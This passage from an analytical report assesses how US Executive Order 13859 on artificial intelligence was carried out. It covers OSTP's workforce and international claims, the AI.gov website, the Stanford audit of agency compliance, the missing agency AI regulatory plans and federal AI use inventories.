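The order called for new recommendations on education and jobs from the Select Committee on AI within 90 days. Nine months after that deadline, OSTP wrote that the committee "is providing expertise" to the National Council for the American Worker, and that the recommendations would become part of a national workforce strategy. The Year One report does not describe any of the recommendations.

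Agencies also had to consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and training programmes. OSTP listed more than 40 programmes that it said were supporting students and early-career researchers in AI. Only one, the Energy Department's Artificial Intelligence Summer Institute, has AI in its name. Others include a marine policy fellowship and a programme in marine resource economics. These could belong on the list, since a student of fish populations may well use machine learning. But OSTP did not give the number of AI students in any of the programmes, before or after the order, so readers cannot tell from the list whether that number changed.

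The order's preference for US citizens in these programmes raises a different problem, because training only citizens would miss a large part of the workforce that OSTP said was in short supply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy, estimated in 2019 that more than half of the country's AI workforce was born abroad, as were about two thirds of its graduate students in AI-related fields. Most foreign students who earn doctorates in these fields stay to work in the United States.

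There is a reasonable case for preferring citizens, because they can take government and defense jobs that need a security clearance, and because public fellowships can draw more Americans into a field where they are a minority of graduate students. The practical effect was probably small. Some of the main fellowships on the list, including NSF's for graduate students, were already closed to most foreign students, and universities could still employ foreign students on research grants.

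The workforce chapter leaves out immigration policy, which has a much larger influence on foreign researchers. It warns of "a growing shortage of AI technical talent" but proposes only education and training to fill the gap. In June 2020, four months after the report, Trump suspended the entry of most new workers on H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. He presented the measure as protection for American workers during the pandemic. The suspension also made the shortage harder to fix quickly, since training a new doctoral student takes about five years.

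### International work

The international chapter of the Year One report is mainly about the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments adopted in May 2019. OSTP wrote in the summary that the United States "led historic efforts" to develop the principles, and in the chapter that it "joined with" other countries to advance them.

The OECD's own account supports the second version. The OECD convened more than 50 experts from about 20 governments and from business, trade unions, civil society and universities. A South Korean official chaired the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The OECD then turned the experts' proposals into a formal text, which 42 countries adopted. American officials and companies took part at each stage, and because the OECD works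 by consensus, the United States could have blocked the principles. The United States was therefore an important participant, but saying it "led" the work gives it credit that belongs to a much larger group.

The first half of the text sets out five principles for trustworthy AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be safe and secure, and have someone accountable for it. The second half recommends five policies to governments, including research funding, training and international cooperation. None of this is legally binding. OSTP wrote that the principles reflect the priorities of the American AI Initiative. This is especially true of the second half, though most governments with an AI strategy could have found their own priorities there.

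Kratsios and Parker called the OECD principles the first international statement of their kind, but the chapter also describes an earlier one. In 2018 ministers from the G7, a group of seven large democracies, signed a statement on AI that supported privacy, safety and accountability. The OECD text is more systematic and has many more signatories, so it can fairly be called the first full set of AI principles that governments agreed on, although they had agreed on the ideas before.

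The G20 adopted principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019, under Japan's presidency. As OSTP said, this greatly widened their reach, but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. OSTP presented the principles as a commitment by "like-minded democracies" and, in the same chapter, criticised authoritarian governments for using AI against their own citizens. If democratic and authoritarian governments can sign the same principles, the wording is probably too general to restrain any of them.

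The chapter does not mention the Global Partnership on AI, the main international initiative that the United States was then refusing to join. Canada and France had proposed it as a body in which experts would study AI and advise governments. By early 2020 the United States was the only G7 member holding out. Its officials worried that the partnership would duplicate the OECD's work and lead to heavy regulation. OSTP put the first objection more diplomatically in the Year One report, noting that many organisations were "pursuing overlapping initiatives" and that it preferred those with "established infrastructure".

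The administration changed its mind within months and joined the Global Partnership on AI in May 2020. Kratsios argued that democracies needed to work together on AI in response to China's use of the technology for surveillance and control. The partnership began work in June with 15 founding members, including the United States. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work, which was close to what the United States had originally wanted.

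OSTP cited two examples of cooperation with single countries, a 2017 science agreement with Britain and a 2018 joint statement with France. Both came before the order and covered science and technology in general. OSTP also promised to seek partnerships on AI itself, and the government formed at least one, signing a declaration with Britain on cooperation in AI research in September 2020.

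## How much of the order was carried out, and could the public check?

By late 2022, outside researchers could confirm that the government had carried out nine of the order's 23 duties. They found one clear failure and could not establish what had happened to the other 13. The White House had launched a website to bring the initiative's work together, but it did little to help people check whether agencies had followed the order.

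### AI.gov

Michael Kratsios, then deputy chief technology officer, announced AI.gov on 19 March 2019 at a conference run by *The Economist*. At first the address only redirected visitors to a page on whitehouse.gov. According to FedScoop's *The White House now has a special webpage for its AI efforts*, the page began with the order, followed by sections on the Select Committee, agency programmes, training and "AI with American Values". Kratsios called it a "real hub for all the AI projects being done across the agencies", but FedScoop found links to only some of them and described the page as essentially the order rewritten for general readers. It was a reasonable introduction for people who wouldn't read the order itself, but none of the sections FedScoop described tracked the order's deadlines.

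Two days later the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected in *White House Launches AI Website, Questions About Public Input Remain* (2019) that the site "still provides no opportunities for public input". It also complained that the congressional advisory commission on AI had held its first meeting in secret. The year before, EPIC and nearly 100 experts and scientific organisations had petitioned the Select Committee to take account of public views, and EPIC says the petition succeeded.

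EPIC was right about the website, but the public could comment elsewhere. The government asked for comments on the research plan in 2018, on technical standards and federal data in 2019, and on its draft principles for regulating AI in January 2020. It published these requests in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, which lobbyists and law firms follow but most people never see. That may help explain why the data request drew only 28 comments.

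President Biden's science office relaunched AI.gov on 5 May 2021 as the website of the National AI Initiative, the programme Congress had created that January. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021) promised policy documents, examples of AI in use and news from agencies. The site later added a library of agency publications, the lists in which agencies disclose their uses of AI, and the names of agencies' chief AI officers, which made it much more useful to anyone trying to check on the government.

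The second Trump administration replaced that site in 2025. An early version of the new site became public by accident in June, and Mintz's *AI.gov Disclosure Reveals Trump’s AI Plans Ahead of July Deadline* (2025) described its aim as speeding up innovation in government. TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’* (2025) reported that the site launched on 23 July was instead built around Trump's new AI Action Plan.

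In October 2026, the plan was still the main feature of the home page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Below it, the White House listed its AI documents under four headings: executive orders, fact sheets, remarks and articles. Executive Order 13859 was the last of the 13 orders, with a link to the archived website of Trump's first term. Visitors could find the order easily, but no heading covered what agencies had done to carry it out.

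### The Stanford audit

Three researchers at Stanford University, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, carried out the main independent test. They first published their results on 20 December 2022 in a Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*. Their 2023 conference paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, gives the full method.

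They examined Executive Order 13859 and two later measures: Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, on agencies' own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They read each text line by line and listed every instruction that an official or agency "shall" do something. After excluding one that was not yet due, they had 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence on each.

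Lawrence and colleagues counted a requirement as implemented even if the work was late. If a requirement had no definite end product, such as an instruction to "consider" something, they looked for strong public signs that agencies were acting on it. They generally gave agencies the benefit of the doubt, and marked a requirement as unknown when there was too little public information to decide.

| Measure | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
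|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

The white paper's main finding was that the researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. That is true but makes the result sound better than it was, since 12 out of 45 is 27%. (The conference paper gives 11 in one place, but its percentages and appendix both fit 12.) The researchers could verify 39% of the requirements in the American AI Initiative's order, a higher share than for either of the other two measures. The appendix also lists the results by section of the order, so they can be sorted by subject.

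| Subject in Executive Order 13859 | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Data | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Computing and federal technology | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Regulation and standards | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Workforce | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Protection of the US advantage | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| General objectives | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On data, the two duties confirmed as carried out were asking the public what it wanted and investigating what stood in the way. It is unknown whether agencies carried out the duties to make data easier to find and use, because they left little public record of any improvements.

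The researchers could not confirm that any of the three workforce duties had been carried out. One required the Select Committee to make recommendations on education and jobs, due in May 2019. The committee may have sent them to the officials concerned, but the researchers found no public record that it did.

The result on computing looks too generous. For the instruction to favour AI on government supercomputers, Lawrence and colleagues cited a page on AI.gov that listed six computing resources for AI researchers. Scientists can use such a page to find out where to apply for computer time, but it isn't evidence that AI projects got more of it than before. "Unknown" would have been a safer verdict, and would have made the order's total eight out of 23.

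The evidence on research funding is stronger because agencies reported their AI spending every year. But the researchers also accepted the government's progress reports as evidence that agencies had made AI a priority, and the agencies themselves had supplied the material for those reports.

Lawrence and colleagues counted the action plan to protect the American advantage as unknown in their results, but elsewhere in the paper they gave the related security memorandum as an example of a requirement not implemented. "Unknown" is fairer for the plan, since the order allowed officials to keep it classified.

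Deadlines seem to have helped a little. The researchers confirmed that five of the 11 duties with deadlines had been carried out, compared with four of the 12 without. But at least three of those five missed their deadlines. The data request was two months late, and the cloud computing recommendations and the regulation memorandum were each 15 months late.

A duty that nobody could verify may still have been carried out. Several such duties consisted of one committee advising another, which rarely produces a public document. The audit also gives every duty the same weight, so publishing a notice counts as much as opening the government's data to researchers. The results reflect on two administrations, because Biden had been president for almost two years by November 2022.

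Lawrence and colleagues argued that the difficulty of finding out whether agencies had carried out the order was itself a finding. Trump did not require agencies to publish most of their work under the order. That excuses the agencies for not publishing it, but it also means that Trump designed an order that left the public unable to check most of that work.

### From draft principles to agency plans

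The AI regulatory document that Kratsios and Parker called the first of its kind was a set of draft principles that OMB released for comment in January 2020. It was guidance for agencies on how to regulate private uses of AI, so it placed no duties on companies. The final version had been due in August 2019.

OMB issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. It contains ten principles:

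- public trust in AI
- public participation
- scientific integrity and the quality of information
- risk assessment and management
- benefits and costs
- flexibility
- fairness and non-discrimination
- disclosure and transparency
- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

OMB told agencies to avoid action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". It suggested alternatives to new rules, such as guidance for a particular industry, pilot projects with exemptions from existing rules, and voluntary standards.

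The memorandum also required each agency with regulatory powers to fill in a template for its AI plan. The template covered the agency's legal authority over AI, the AI information it collected from the businesses it regulates, any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information, the barriers and priority uses that outsiders had raised, and any regulation it was planning. The plans were due on 17 May 2021, and agencies had to post them on their websites. A company developing a medical or financial AI product could then have looked up which agency had authority over the product and what that agency intended to do.

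Lawrence and colleagues looked for the plans of 41 agencies at the web address OMB had prescribed, through Google, through each agency's own search page and on AI.gov. They found five plans; the other 36 agencies, or 88%, had not published one a year and a half after the deadline.

Only one of the five plans gave OMB much of what it wanted. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, along with 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned actions. Veterans Affairs reported no authority over AI, but listed 14 priority uses and named three privacy laws as barriers. The Environmental Protection Agency also reported no authority and mentioned a few uses that interested it. The US Agency for International Development had nothing to report under any heading, and the Energy Department wrote "None" in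 every section.

"None" can be an honest answer, since a foreign aid agency, for example, has little reason to regulate AI companies. An empty plan at least shows the public that the agency considered the question. But only one of the 41 agencies had used a plan to tell the public what powers it had over AI.

The 88% figure depends on which agencies had to comply, and the government never published a list. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the Select Committee but got no answer, so they made their own list from cabinet-level bodies, independent regulators and the aid agency. It includes OMB, OSTP and a small commission that hears disputes about mine safety, and some of these probably had no duty to file. But a stricter list would still show a serious failure, because it would include the Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of aircraft and automated cars and had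 published no plan.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of technical staff, weak leadership and vague instructions. Timing probably mattered too, because Trump's officials wrote the memorandum in their last weeks in office and the plans fell due four months into Biden's presidency. The researchers acknowledged that agencies may put less effort into a policy they do not expect to last.

The work on technical standards went much better. NIST asked for comments on its standards plan in spring 2019 and published it on 9 August, a day before the order's deadline. In the plan, NIST recommended that agencies learn more about standards, fund research on how to measure whether AI is trustworthy, and work with companies and other countries.

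It was public knowledge that NIST had to write this plan. The agency AI plans also had a deadline and a prescribed web address, but no one had said publicly which agencies had to write them. The NIST document was only a plan, however, and private bodies write most American technical standards. NIST's best-known later work in this area is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress called for in the National AI Initiative Act and NIST published in January 2023.

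### The government's own use of AI

The Year One report made a promise about the government's own use of AI, and Trump followed up with Executive Order 13960. It set nine principles for that use and required most civilian agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year.

The first inventories were due in March 2022. By November, Lawrence and colleagues could find no inventory for 23 of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had identified as using or considering machine learning. The published inventories were uneven. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, many of them in scientific research. The Department of Homeland Security left out the face recognition system that border officers use to check travellers, although its border agency had a public website about it. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after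 their white paper came out, so outside pressure may have helped.

Compliance later improved. In 2024 Biden's OMB told agencies to publish plans for governing their own use of AI, or to state in writing that they used none. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of the 35 large agencies it examined had done one or the other, compared with the 12% that had published AI plans under Executive Order 13859.

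That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier group included many small regulators. A fairer comparison uses only the government's 24 main agencies, as defined by a 1990 law on financial management. Nineteen of them were on the earlier list, and five of those (26%) had published an agency AI plan. All 24 filed the 2024 documents, most by the deadline and the rest within weeks. The newer task was probably easier, since an agency can describe its own software more readily than its legal powers over an industry. But agencies without AI were also asked to say so, which made the newer documents easier to check than the earlier plans, when nobody could tell what an agency's silence meant.

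Federal use of AI has grown quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that the uses listed by 11 agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times the 2023 total. Five large agencies account for over half of these uses. Some of the growth comes from clearer instructions on what to report.

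Public information about risk remains incomplete. Agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeal process for "high-impact" uses, which can affect people's rights or safety. Brookings found that agencies left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025. The Trump administration had also narrowed the category from AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, as it was defined under Biden, to AI that is the principal basis for one. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 32 lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement.

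### Is the order still in force?

Executive Order 13859 still appears to be in force. An executive order normally lasts until a president revokes or replaces it, or Congress or a court overrides it. Biden left this one in place, and Trump's White House still listed it on AI.gov in October 2026. That list is good evidence but not proof, because it is not a legal register. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but Brookings noted that his budget office kept the chief AI officers and inventories that agencies already had.

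The order now has little practical effect. Its fixed deadlines passed years ago, and later orders and laws cover most of the same subjects. The main duty agencies still visibly carry out is the yearly report on AI research spending, which Congress has since also required by law.
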